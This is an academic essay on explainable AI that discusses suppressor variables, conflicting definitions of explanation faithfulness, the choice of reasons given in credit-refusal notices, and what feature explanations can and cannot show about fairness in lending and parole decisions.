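y = z, x1 = z + d, x2 = d, f(x1, x2) = x1 − x2 = z

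The model is always right. Suppose also that heavy crates hold no more fruit, on average, than light ones. Then we can't predict the amount of fruit from the weight of the empty crate alone, but the model still needs that weight. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to remove irrelevant variation from another feature.

Whether the model "uses" the weight of the crate depends on what we mean by "uses". If someone changes only the number entered for the empty crate, the output changes. If someone moves the same fruit into a heavier crate, both inputs rise by the same amount and the output stays the same.

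Marginal and conditional Shapley values both give the crate, a suppressor, nonzero credit, though the conditional values, which are true to the data, give it a smaller share. If the average crate weighs 3 kg and holds 10 kg of fruit, the output for a 5 kg crate that also holds 10 kg is exactly average, so the credits must add up to zero. The marginal values are +2 for the full weight and −2 for the empty weight, since each is 2 kg above average. For the conditional values, suppose that fruit and crates vary around their averages in the same way. Someone who knew only that the full crate weighed 15 kg, 2 kg more than average, would attribute half of the excess to fruit and expect 11 kg of fruit. The credit for the empty weight is then ½(10 − 10) + ½(10 − 11) = −0.5, and the full weight gets +0.5.

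Haufe, Wilming and colleagues use almost the same example in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024, revised April 2026), and they also give a medical one. A disease may affect blood pressure but be unrelated to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model will use age to correct the reading. A researcher who sees "age" on a list of important features may wrongly conclude that the disease is related to age. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes the opposite mistake, in which a doctor who knows that a feature is unrelated to the disease distrusts the model for using it. The paper also says that nobody knows how much suppressors distort explanations in practice.

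Haufe and colleagues propose that an explanation method should give a feature a non-zero score only if the feature is statistically associated with the variable the model is meant to predict. They call this the statistical association property. LIME, counterfactual explanations, both versions of SHAP and many other methods lack it. The scores they give to unassociated features can also be large. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes cases where a model gives the suppressor more than twice the weight of the informative feature.

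Common tests of fidelity do not detect the problem. They delete a feature and check whether the model gets worse. The model does get worse without the weight of the empty crate, so a method that treats this weight as important passes. Haufe and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the tests. A defender of the separation thesis would say that the tests gave the right answer, because the model does depend on this weight.

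Both are right, but about different questions, which is why Haufe and colleagues call for formal definitions of what makes an explanation correct. Like Freiesleben and König, they want researchers to start with a question, but they also want it stated mathematically before anyone designs a method. LIME's inventors, for example, never defined which features it should highlight, so there is no standard for checking its output. With a formal question, researchers could test a method on artificial data for which they know the answer.

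There would then be several kinds of correctness. A developer deciding which inputs to delete needs to know that the model cannot work without x2, while a scientist looking for signs of a disease needs to know that x2 is not one. Haufe's own method, Pattern, suits the scientist. It relates the model to one feature at a time and correctly gives x2, the suppressor, a score of zero, but a developer who deleted x2 because of that score would ruin the model.

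The statistical association property has a drawback too, because it can exclude features that matter only in combination. For example, suppose a light has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict whether the light is on. Any method with the property would have to score both switches at zero, although together they control the light completely. Haufe and colleagues mention hidden interactions between genes as something people hope XAI will discover, and a strict test of one feature at a time could rule those out.

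The argument that a model's formula does not show what role a feature plays is more convincing. Suppose another model also computes x1 − x2, but x1 is a person's income and x2 is a debt payment that varies independently of it. In this model x2 contributes information of its own, whereas in the crate model it only cancels something out. The formulas are identical, so anyone who wants to know how a feature helps a model must also study the data.

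### The model-world matrix

Haufe also co-authored the paper in which Afroogh and colleagues criticise XAI for confusing models with the world. They set out the possible relations in a four-cell matrix, which the statements below apply to the lender.

| | About the model | About the world |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Type 1: correctly finding a cause inside the model. "Her clean record caused the approval." | Type 3: correctly finding a cause inside the model and assuming that it operates in the world. "Her clean record caused the approval, so clean records cause people to repay." |
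| Correlational | Type 2: mistaking a correlation in the model for a cause. "The lender approves more people in District A, so her address caused the approval." | Type 4: using a correlation in the model to explain the world. "The lender approves more people in District A, so living there makes people repay." |

The matrix is a useful list of mistakes, but it leaves out some correct statements. One is "The lender approves 80% of applicants from District A", a true correlation that nobody has mistaken for a cause. Another is a correct explanation of why people repay, which an economist might reach by combining the model with other evidence.

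Afroogh and colleagues use a study from neuroradiology, the imaging of the brain and nervous system, to show how the confusion arises. In *Exploring the performance and explainability of fine-tuned BERT models*, Talebi, Tong and colleagues (2024) trained language models on about 88,000 scan orders. A model read the doctor's reason for requesting a scan and chose one of ten imaging protocols. A method called integrated gradients then scored each word's influence on the choice.

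Talebi and colleagues tested the scores by deleting words. Deleting the words with the highest scores lowered the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, from 0.89 to 0.62, while deleting those with the lowest scores lowered it only to 0.86. A radiologist also rated how much the words mattered for each protocol. The team concluded that the scores were valid, and looked for systematic errors in the model by examining the words that scored high when the model answered wrongly.

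Afroogh and colleagues interpret the study very differently. They write that the scores often missed the words that mattered clinically and emphasised generic ones, and conclude that the highlighting frequently misrepresented the model's reasoning. Later in the paper they are less sure, and say that the model may have relied on the wrong words, the method may have misdescribed the model, or the deletion test may have missed a larger group of words that drove the predictions. Salmonn Talebi and Mohammad Mofrad co-wrote both papers.

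The more cautious passage is the better one. The radiologist's disagreement cannot by itself show that the scores misdescribe the model, and neither can a mismatch with an expert's outline of a tumour. Drawing that conclusion confuses the model with the world, as Afroogh and colleagues warn. If a word passes the deletion test but a radiologist considers it irrelevant, the model most likely relies on poor evidence. The test is not conclusive, because deleting words from a note may change the model's output for other reasons.

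### Whose mistake is it?

Afroogh and colleagues ask why a field that studies only models would seek doctors' trust. They point out that XAI researchers talk of "reasons" and "decision factors", and that companies sell their tools for medical decisions, so doctors naturally assume they are learning something about patients.

A defender of the separation thesis can answer part of this. Radiologists already have a theory of disease, so they don't need an explanation of the model to supply one. They need to know how the model works. If they learn that it relies on generic words, they can use their medical knowledge to decide not to rely on it. So a model-centered field has a good reason to talk to doctors, but not to aim at increasing their trust, because an accurate account of a bad model should reduce it.

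The defender can also reply that someone has misread the explanation. In Types 3 and 4, someone draws a conclusion about the world that does not follow from a statement about the model. "The rule depends on the repayment record" remains true even if someone takes it to mean that clean records cause repayment. This reply does not cover Type 2, which is a mistake about the model itself and therefore a failure of fidelity.

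The reply is also weaker when the misreading is predictable. A pharmacist who knows that most patients misunderstand the instructions on a bottle cannot blame only the patients. Researchers who call a feature "important" know the word has an everyday meaning, and those who sell the result to hospitals know who will read it. The explanation may still be true, but both groups are partly responsible for how people interpret it.

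The suppressor variable creates a harder case, because a doctor can go wrong even when she reads the explanation correctly. Suppose she learns that the model depends on age, understands this as a statement about the model, and rejects the model because age has no connection with the disease. She does not know that the model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading, and she cannot learn this from being told that the explanation is about the model.

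### What a label can settle

Saying whether an explanation is about the model or the world does end some disputes. The marginal and conditional values for the lender are correct answers to different questions, and they no longer appear to conflict once each is stated with its question.

But the label has to be more exact than "model" or "world". Marginal and conditional values both describe the lender's outputs, so "about the model" would fit either. An adequate label for the district's 0.15 might be "Learning that she lives in District A raises our estimate of her chance of approval, but changing her address would not change the decision." For causal values, the label would also need to state the assumed reason why records and districts are correlated.

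Even an exact label may not work as intended. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the version of Shapley values analysts rated clearest was one that draws each missing feature separately, as if the features were unrelated. The paper suggests that people may find explanations that are true to the model easier to follow. But people can find an explanation clear without understanding it correctly, and drawing features separately makes impossible combinations more common.

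A label also can't determine which description someone should get. A woman who lives outside District A and has no clean record gets a conditional value of −0.15 for her address and a marginal value of 0. If she wants to know whether moving would help, the 0 is the right answer, and the −0.15 could lead her to pay for a move that wouldn't help. A researcher who wants to know how applicants from her district fare with this lender needs the −0.15, because the 0 leaves that information out.

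## Can fidelity be defined without a purpose?

A defender of the separation thesis can say that people should get the most faithful description of a model. Fidelity is supposed to be a standard that requires no view about users, fairness or trust. But researchers have to define it as a calculation before they can test anything, and they have done so in many ways. If choosing among these calculations depends on what the explanation is for, then fidelity can't be defined without a purpose.

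### One approval, two winners

Suppose another lender's model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and higher scores favour approval. Anyone with both a steady job and a long credit history scores 0.9. Everyone else scores 0.5 if they have a guarantor, who promises to repay if the borrower doesn't, and 0.2 if they don't. One applicant has a steady job, a long credit history and a guarantor, so she scores 0.9. If the lender gives her only one reason, which is more faithful, "You have a guarantor" or "You have a steady job"?

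In 2020 Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures for explanations that pick out the important words in a text, and the measures work for loan applications too. Let s(x) be the score and R the set of features that the explanation names. Then

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

A better explanation has lower sufficiency, meaning the features it names come closer to reproducing the score on their own, and higher comprehensiveness, meaning the score falls further without them.

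| Explanation | Score with only this | Sufficiency | Score without this | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Steady job | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The guarantor is the better explanation by sufficiency and the worse one by comprehensiveness. Sufficiency measures how close the woman would come to her score with only the named feature, and comprehensiveness measures how much her score would fall without it. A guarantor alone would get her to 0.5, but losing him would not lower her score while she has the job and the credit history. The job alone would add nothing to her score, but losing it would lower her score by 0.4.

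Dasgupta and colleagues use "sufficiency" for a different measure, where higher scores are better. Subhash and colleagues found that papers often use one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity.

A third measure, infidelity, applies to feature attributions. Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues introduced it in 2019:

infidelity = average of ( φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

Here I is a change to the inputs, which the researcher draws from a chosen distribution. The attribution φ predicts that the score will fall by φ·I, and the square brackets contain the actual fall. The measure is the average squared error of these predictions, so lower is better.

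Suppose a researcher removes one of the woman's three features at a time. Her score falls by 0.4 without the job, 0.4 without the credit history and 0 without the guarantor. An attribution with those three numbers has an infidelity of 0. If the researcher instead removes two features at a time, the score falls by 0.4 without the job and the history, and by 0.7 without the guarantor and either of the others. The attribution with an infidelity of 0 now gives 0.2 to the job, 0.2 to the history and 0.5 to the guarantor. The guarantor has gone from irrelevant to most important, although the model, the applicant and the measure are the same.

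### What a measure has to specify

Shanklin and colleagues call two measures "rank-non-equivalent" if they can rank the same two explanations of an output in opposite orders. They prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent. Their proof compares three attributions for one model with four yes-or-no features, and each measure ranks a different attribution best. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the conflict does not depend on a model that behaves strangely.

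To show where such conflicts come from, they write many measures in one form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

Faith(e; x, s) = A[ ℓ(ω; s) ], with each comparison ω drawn from ν

The explanation is e. The distribution ν determines which altered inputs the researcher compares with the original. The assessment rule ℓ determines which model responses count in the explanation's favour. The aggregation rule A combines the results into one number. Shanklin and colleagues fit eight published measures into this form.

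| Measure | Comparisons | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the named features | A large fall in the score | None needed, since there is one comparison |
| Sufficiency | The input with only the named features | A score that stays high | None needed, since there is one comparison |
| Infidelity | The input after changes drawn at random | A small squared error in the predicted change | Average |
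| Faithfulness correlation | The input with random sets of features replaced | Larger total attributions going with larger falls | Correlation |
| Prediction gap on important features | The input with its top-ranked features disturbed | A large change in either direction | Average |

Small differences in these choices can change how an explanation is rated. Suppose an explanation of someone's approval cites an old loan default, and removing the default would raise the model's score. The explanation does badly on comprehensiveness, which counts only a fall in the score, but it could do well on the prediction gap, which counts a large change in either direction.

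Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons for the conflict. Researchers might have rival ideas of what fidelity is, as people do of fairness. They might agree on exactly what to measure but have imperfect instruments, like thermometers that differ by a degree. Or they might share a general requirement that leaves some choices open, and make those choices differently. Shanklin and colleagues favour the third. They think faithfulness is one relation between a model and an explanation, but an "incompletely specified" one.

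Their best argument for this does not depend on the formalism. Fidelity is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate. "Guarantor" is not a definite claim. It is false if it means "Without a guarantor she would have scored lower", but true if it means "A guarantor alone would have got her more than half of her score". We can't tell from the word alone which meaning to test, so we have to look at how people will use the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg took a similar view in 2021, when they called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and proposed to complete it with the causal story that people attribute to an explanation.

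The case against the first diagnosis is less secure. Shanklin and colleagues point out that all eight measures share a standard of accuracy, since each compares the model's scores on different inputs. But the functional covers only measures that do this, which excludes tests that retrain the model and accounts of what happens inside it, where a rival idea of fidelity would be most likely to appear. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and to explanations that name a set of features.

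### Choosing the reasons for a refusal

Shanklin and colleagues list three kinds of considerations that could justify completing the requirement one way rather than another. Explanatory considerations concern the form of the explanation and what it is supposed to explain. Institutional ones come from rules about what someone must disclose, and normative ones from the purposes that disclosure serves.

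Subhash and colleagues give examples of how purpose determines which mistakes matter. A loan applicant who plans to act on a list of features needs every item on it to make a difference, so false positives are a serious problem. A scientist looking for protein interactions in a model may prefer a longer list with some false leads she can weed out over a short one that omits a discovery.

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on the notices in which US creditors must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. In 2022 Vijayan Nair and colleagues, at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed a procedure for choosing those reasons when a machine-learning model makes the decision. The bank later applied for a patent. The procedure has four steps:

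1. The bank groups related inputs into factors that an applicant could understand, such as credit history.
2. It chooses a reference profile, which is a set of values that the model would approve.
3. It uses Shapley's rule to divide the difference in predicted risk between the reference profile and the applicant among the factors. This version is called baseline Shapley, because it fills in missing factors with the reference values.
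4. It names the factors with the largest shares.

The procedure is used to produce explanations, but Shanklin and colleagues prove that it ranks notices of a given length exactly as a variant of faithfulness correlation would. A bank that adopts the procedure therefore also adopts a measure of fidelity, even if no one at the bank chose one. Shanklin and colleagues examine two of the choices in that measure.

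The first is the reference profile. Suppose a model adds one point of risk for each missed payment and one for every 10% of a credit limit in use. It refuses a man who has three missed payments and uses 60% of his limit. If he is compared with someone who barely passed, who had one missed payment and used 50% of their limit, missed payments account for two points of the difference and credit use for one. If he is compared with an excellent customer, who had no missed payments and used 10%, missed payments account for three points and credit use for five. His main reason for refusal changes from missed payments to credit use, although nothing about him or the model has changed.

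Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the passing score in this setting. The notice explains why the creditor refused the application instead of approving it, so the natural comparison is with the standard for approval. The official interpretation of the regulation lists comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as one acceptable method. Applicants should also learn from the notice where they fell short. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but Nair and colleagues illustrated the procedure with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every input.

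The institutional support is weaker than the other two kinds because the same official text also accepts a comparison with all applicants, so the rules permit a reference near the passing score but do not require one. Most of the justification comes from what the notice is meant to explain and what it should do for the person who receives it.

The other choice is how to treat factors that work together, and here Shanklin and colleagues find no settled answer. In their example a short credit history and high credit use raise the risk by 4 units, but only in combination. Past delinquency adds 3 units and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. (The units are log-odds, a rescaling of the probability of default.)

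| Factor | Baseline Shapley share | Fall in risk if only this changed |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. But correcting the history or the credit use alone would help the applicant more than correcting either of those. If a credit bureau had misreported her credit use, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

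Ranking factors by what a single correction would achieve fails in a different case. Suppose a penalty of 4 applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so a ranking by single corrections gives both factors 0, while baseline Shapley gives each 2. The law does not specify which ranking to use. It requires creditors to give the actual principal reasons, but not to say how or why a factor counted against someone. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a bank using the Shapley ranking still has to justify letting shares of a joint effect decide which reasons people see. They leave the assessment rule and the use of a correlation for later work.

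We know every number in this example, so more research on the model would not settle what "principal reason" means. Different purposes of the notice suggest different meanings. Congress wanted notices to discourage discrimination as well as to educate consumers. An investigator looking for discrimination may care most about a factor that the applicant could never change.

### Conflicting results in experiments

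These reversals come from models that researchers built to make a point, but similar ones appear in experiments. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) studied saliency maps, which are attributions for the pixels of an image. They trained a network to sort small pictures into ten categories and drew maps with four methods. They also included an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without using the network.

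One test deletes pixels in order, starting with those the map marks as most relevant. If the map is good, the network's confidence should fall quickly. Another test starts with the least relevant pixels, so confidence should fall slowly. When Tomsett and colleagues deleted pixels by setting them to the average colour, the two tests ranked the methods in opposite orders. The edge detector was among the best methods when the least relevant pixels were deleted first.

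The edge detector's map was drawn without the model, but by luck it showed fairly accurately which pixels could be deleted safely. The edge detector gives low ratings to large patches of a single colour, and the network could do without those patches. A measure of fidelity that favours this map may therefore not be broken, although the map was a bad guide to which pixels the network depends on most.

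The rankings also varied from picture to picture. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking for every picture and 0 means chance, the most consistent measure reached 0.48. Researchers who use this statistic often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. Tomsett and colleagues used one network and one set of pictures, and they caution that their results show what is possible and may not be typical.

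In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on a standard image classifier, replacing the deleted pixels with zeros, averages, random noise and other values. They found that the ranking of the methods depended heavily on which replacement they used. They also proved that the best method changes with the replacement even when the model is a simple weighted sum.

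Suppose a model computes an applicant's score by doubling her years in her job and adding her years of credit history, and an applicant has one year in her job and five years of history. Setting the job to zero lowers her score by two points and setting the history to zero lowers it by five, so the history matters more by this measure. But adding a year to the job raises the score by two points and adding a year to the history raises it by one, so the job matters more by that measure. Fidelity tests that set features to zero therefore favour methods that multiply each weight by the feature's value, while tests that add random noise favour methods that use the weight alone. This conflict is not caused by noisy data or the complexity of neural networks.

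However, Picard and colleagues also found what looks more like a technical fault in the insertion test, in which researchers start with a blank or meaningless image and restore the most important pixels first. This test gave steadier rankings than deletion did, but 80% of its score came from images very unlike the network's training images. It may therefore measure how the network responds to meaningless images. None of the existing fillings they tried both removed the information in the pixels and kept the image realistic, so they designed a new one intended to balance the two aims. Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice of filling may be a question of purpose in some settings and a technical problem in others.

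*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) gives more support to the view that explanations can be studied separately. The paper tested 13 explanation methods on models that read documents using text, layout and images together, and scored the methods with 17 measures of various qualities. Several of the faithfulness measures agreed moderately or strongly. Monotonicity and a version of infidelity that uses random noise were identified as unreliable.

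Shanklin and colleagues would read the result for infidelity differently. A measure that agrees with none of the others may be broken, or it may be the only one that tests a particular claim. Agreement between measures is ambiguous too. Saifullah and colleagues rated occlusion the most faithful method overall. Occlusion blanks out parts of the input and tracks how the output changes. Many fidelity tests do much the same, so occlusion may do well partly because its scores measure what those tests measure.

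The conflicts are at least as large for explanations in ordinary language. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two tests of faithfulness to explanations by four language models. On one set of questions, the tests gave opposite results in 48% of cases on average, about as often as two coin tosses differ.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared two automatic classifiers that judged whether language models' step-by-step reasoning was faithful when the models had received a hint. The classifiers agreed on 73.1% of 10,276 cases, but one judged about 83% faithful and the other about 70%, so they would often have agreed by chance. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.28. Both classifiers were supposed to make the same judgment, so they seem to have disagreed because the question lacked clear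 instructions for answering it, rather than because they were answering different questions.

Sarpong and Commey recommend testing each explanation method with several measures and reporting where the results conflict. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also doubts that any one measure is enough for every task. Using several measures is good advice as long as nobody averages the results. If we averaged how far the woman's guarantor would get her and how much she would lose without him, we couldn't learn either one from the result.

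### Choosing a question and finding the answer

Defenders of separation can reasonably reply that a person's purpose determines which question they ask, but not the answer, which depends on the model. A guarantor's sufficiency for the woman with three advantages is 0.4, regardless of who asks or why. Similarly, a driver and a pilot need different figures for the distance from Paris to Lyon, because the road is longer than the straight line, but that doesn't make distance a matter of values. Shanklin and colleagues agree that judgments of faithfulness are "determinate" once someone has fixed the specification.

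A bank or regulator cannot change whether a reason is faithful by wanting a different answer. This preserves what defenders of separation most wanted to protect, a test that persuasion cannot influence. The purpose also doesn't have to be moral. For example, a developer who wants to know which input to repair can choose a measure without any view about justice.

But anyone who gives this reply can no longer treat "faithful" as a complete description of an explanation. Anyone who ranks methods by fidelity has to say which comparisons they made and what they counted as success. This is a problem for the strong separation thesis, on which accuracy is the only standard an explanation ever has to meet. The lender cannot decide from accuracy alone whether to mention the guarantor or the job, because each is the accurate answer to a different question.

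Some explanations can be compared without specifying a purpose. Naming the steady job and the long credit history gives a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.4. This is better than "guarantor" on both measures, and better than "steady job" on one and equal on the other. But the measures still conflict when the lender can name two features. Naming the job and the guarantor instead gives 0.4 and 0.7, which is worse on sufficiency but better on comprehensiveness. The conflict disappears only when the lender names all three features, which gives 0 and 0.7, and no other explanation beats that on either measure. The lender has to choose between the measures only if it must leave something out, and such limits exist for the sake of readers.

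A defender might therefore propose dropping the limit and publishing the answer to every question. That takes a table of eight scores for three yes-or-no features, but more than a million for 20. A table that size reproduces the model instead of summarizing it, and is too large for anyone to read.

Another option is to look inside the model and compare intermediate values, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose. Suppose the lender's program first checks for a steady job and a long history and, if it finds both, returns 0.9 without reading the guarantor's details. Then the guarantor played no part in the woman's score, and we can establish this without specifying a purpose.

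This works for a short program, and it is probably the defender's best way to define fidelity without a purpose. But in a large neural network, almost every input affects almost every intermediate value at least slightly. Someone has to decide which effects are small enough to leave out, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves regard the choice of a precision measure as value-laden.

Choosing the question to suit a purpose also creates a practical problem, because the person choosing may already know the answers. Picard and colleagues warn that researchers could choose how to fill in deleted pixels to favour a particular method. A bank could likewise try several reference profiles and keep the one that gives the least embarrassing reasons, and every number it reported would still be correct. The bank could guard against the suspicion that it had done this by choosing its measure, and explaining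 the choice, before seeing any results.

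## What can an explanation show about fairness?

Suppose the lender that uses only repayment records explains its rule exactly, so there is no doubt about the explanation's fidelity. The rule doesn't use an applicant's district, yet the lender approves 80% of applicants from District A and 20% of applicants from elsewhere. People can still reasonably suspect that the lender is unfair, even though its explanation is accurate and complete.

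### Two measures of fairness

Researchers who study the fairness of algorithms usually start with outcomes. The simplest criterion, demographic parity, requires a model to approve the same share of each group:

P(approved | District A) = P(approved | elsewhere)

The lender fails, because 0.8 is not equal to 0.2. Another criterion, equality of opportunity, compares only the people who qualify. For a lender, those are the people who would repay:

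P(approved | would repay, District A) = P(approved | would repay, elsewhere)

This is an error-rate criterion, because it requires the lender to make one kind of error, rejecting people who would have repaid, equally often in both groups. Whether the lender meets it depends on facts that appear neither in its rule nor in its approval rates. Here are two possibilities for 100 applicants:

| | District A | Elsewhere |
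|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Approved | 40 | 10 |
| Would repay, if only people with clean records would | 40 | 10 |
| Share of these approved | 100% | 100% |
| Would repay, if half of the other applicants would too | 45 | 30 |
| Share of these approved | 89% | 33% |

The lender meets the criterion perfectly in the first case and fails it badly in the second, although the rule, explanation and approval rates are the same in both. It can't find out which case is real by waiting for repayments, because the people it rejects never get a loan to repay.

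The two criteria can also conflict. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* that when fewer people in one group qualify, a firm can reach demographic parity by selecting unqualified people from that group. In the first case above, a lender that wanted to approve 25 people from each area would have to reject 15 people in District A who would repay and lend to 15 people elsewhere who would default.

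### From a gap to an injustice

It also matters why clean records are so much rarer outside District A. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, distinguish several ways data can lead to unfair decisions, including when they measure the wrong thing. For example, courts want to predict crime, but they have data on arrests, which vary by neighbourhood and race. The lender's data would have the same fault if people outside District A lacked clean records only because earlier lenders had refused them.

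At other times the data are accurate but reflect an inequality in society. For example, a factory closure might have made people outside District A more likely to default. Kirat and colleagues note that collecting more data helps when a sample leaves some people out, but does not solve either of these problems.

Judging whether the lender is fair requires a norm as well as these facts. Someone who believes that a lender owes applicants only the same standard will accept the 60-point gap, while someone who believes that lenders must not prolong the effects of earlier refusals will object to it. Kirat and colleagues regard the choice among fairness criteria as a social choice, which the law partly makes. US employment guidelines, for instance, treat hiring one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for another as a sign of discrimination. The lender's rates are 0.2 and 0.8, a ratio of about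 a quarter. But employers can defend a rule as a business necessity, and experts dispute the four-fifths threshold.

An explanation is useful in such a dispute because it can show critics which rule to challenge. Kirat and colleagues report that US courts expect people who allege this kind of discrimination to identify which of an employer's rules causes the gap. A faithful explanation of the lender's model would identify the rule about repayment records.

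### Explaining a refusal and justifying it

The explanation shows everyone which rule needs defending. To justify a refusal, the lender would still have to defend at least three claims: that people without clean records are more likely to default, that no equally good rule would turn away fewer reliable people, and that it is fair for applicants to bear the consequences of unequal records.

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, trace this distinction to research on expert systems, early programs that followed hand-written rules. Researchers on those systems distinguished describing how a program worked from justifying what it did. Yet Dodge and colleagues also say that an explanation of a single case attempts to "justify" the decision, even when it only lists the changes that would have altered the result. One of their examples tells people that a defendant would have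 received a more favourable prediction if he had been white. This explains the prediction, but it suggests that the prediction was unfair rather than justifying it.

### Seven claims about explanations and fairness

People who write about AI often mention explanation and fairness together. *Beyond XAI* (2023) cites a survey in which 26 of the 28 sets of AI principles that covered explainability also covered fairness. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviews 175 articles from 2016 or later, sorts their claims about the connection into seven types, and raises objections to each.

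| Explanations are supposed to | An objection from Deck and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Help achieve fairness in general | "Fairness" has several meanings, and some of them conflict |
| Let people report whether a model meets a fairness criterion | The weight a model gives to gender or race does not determine how groups fare |
| Show where unfairness comes from | The answer depends on a definition of discrimination that papers often leave unstated |
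| Help people reduce unfairness | Making a model ignore group differences can harm the group it was meant to help |
| Inform people's judgments about fairness | Explanations can mislead, and some audits do not need them |
| Make people see decisions as fairer | This is a bad aim if the decisions are unfair |
| Let people apply their own ideas of fairness | Popular methods may not give people the information they need |

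Deck and colleagues found three common faults, one of which was that many claims were vague. One review described explainability as the capacity to "reach and guarantee fairness". The lender is a counterexample, since people can understand its rule completely and still dispute whether it is fair. Explanations aren't always necessary either, since anyone with a list of the lender's decisions and the applicants' districts can calculate the two approval rates without knowing the rule.

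Other claims lacked normative grounds, meaning that the researchers gave no reason to regard what they measured as unfair. Several papers treated any reliance on a sensitive feature, such as gender, as unfair. Deck and colleagues object that this assumes differences between groups come only from people's own choices. In their example of college admissions, students who can afford training and repeated attempts may get higher test scores, so the same score can mean different things for different groups. A college that takes this into account may treat applicants more fairly than one that ignores it.

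The third fault was that some researchers took a low importance score for a sensitive feature as a guarantee of demographic parity, which the methods cannot give. Deck and colleagues reply that a low score is neither sufficient nor necessary for parity. It is not sufficient because, in the lender example, the district has no influence on the decision, yet the gap in approval rates is 60 points. It is not necessary either. If the lender forgave a few missed payments outside District A, and so approved 30 of the 40 applicants there without clean records, it would approve 80% of applicants in both places by taking the district into account.

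Deck and colleagues also warn that people can make explanations look fair while the decisions stay biased.

Deck and colleagues looked for articles that made explicit claims about fairness and discarded articles too vague to contain a claim, so their survey does not show how common vague claims are in XAI as a whole. Their objections do not depend on how common such claims are, and the lender's case supports the main ones.

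### What people conclude from explanations

Dodge and colleagues tested how the style of an explanation affects people's judgments of fairness. In September 2018 they recruited 160 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The participants judged predictions about whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Some predictions came from a model that the researchers had trained on Florida data with a known racial bias, and others from a model trained on a version of the data that they had altered to reduce the bias. Each participant saw one of four styles of explanation:

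- how much each feature counted in the model overall
- how often people in the data with each of the defendant's characteristics had reoffended
- which changes to the defendant's features would have altered the prediction
- what had happened to similar defendants

Each participant rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed that the software had made each of six predictions fairly. For two of these, the original model would have predicted differently if the defendant's race alone had been different.

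Participants gave lower fairness ratings to the original model and to predictions that depended on race. The two explanation styles that concerned a single defendant made the difference between cases clearer than the two general styles did. People reacted most strongly when an explanation stated that a different race would have changed the prediction, but only if they already thought using race was unfair. About a third of participants thought using race was fair or were neutral, and they did not rate the original model as less fair than the altered one. People with different norms drew different conclusions from the same facts about the model, as a defender of the separation thesis would expect.

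The evidence for this pattern is not strong. In their first analysis, Dodge and colleagues did not find the combined effect they had predicted (p = 0.66). It appeared (p = 0.03) only after they added participants' attitudes and tried several versions of the analysis. The experiment mainly tested whether people noticed that a model used race, so it provides little evidence about a lender that ignores the district. One participant who had seen explanations of the original model wrote, "The rationale is so basic (no prior offenses) that it has to be fair".

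A later experiment is closer to the lender's case. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked people to predict whether borrowers on the lending site Prosper would repay on time. The researchers added a gender and a university to real loan profiles and gave participants predictions from a model deliberately biased against women. One version of the model used gender, and another used university, with women's colleges as a proxy for gender. The explanations showed how much each feature had pushed the prediction up or down.

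The explanations helped people notice the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used the university. In both cases, people who saw explanations tended to agree more with the biased predictions, even if they had noticed that the model was unfair.

After participants had seen ten borrowers, Goyal and colleagues told them that the model had done badly on demographic parity, and told some of them how closely each university was associated with gender. In the university version, people who learned both facts became better at recognising the unfairness and predicted repayment more often for the disadvantaged group. Learning only the parity result also helped, but only when people also saw explanations. Both facts gave information about the population that the explanations had left out. However, Goyal and colleagues had not mentioned fairness before this point, so part of the improvement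 may have come from prompting people to think about it.

Daish and colleagues tried explaining the bias directly. They asked 48 people in the United States to make parole decisions in three ways: alone, with recommendations from an AI system, and with recommendations plus a chart of how biased the system was and which features contributed to the bias. They then compared how often each person denied parole to Black and to white candidates. The average difference was 27 percentage points when people decided alone, 19 with recommendations and 14 with recommendations and the chart. The researchers conclude that the charts made people's decisions fairer than those they made alone.

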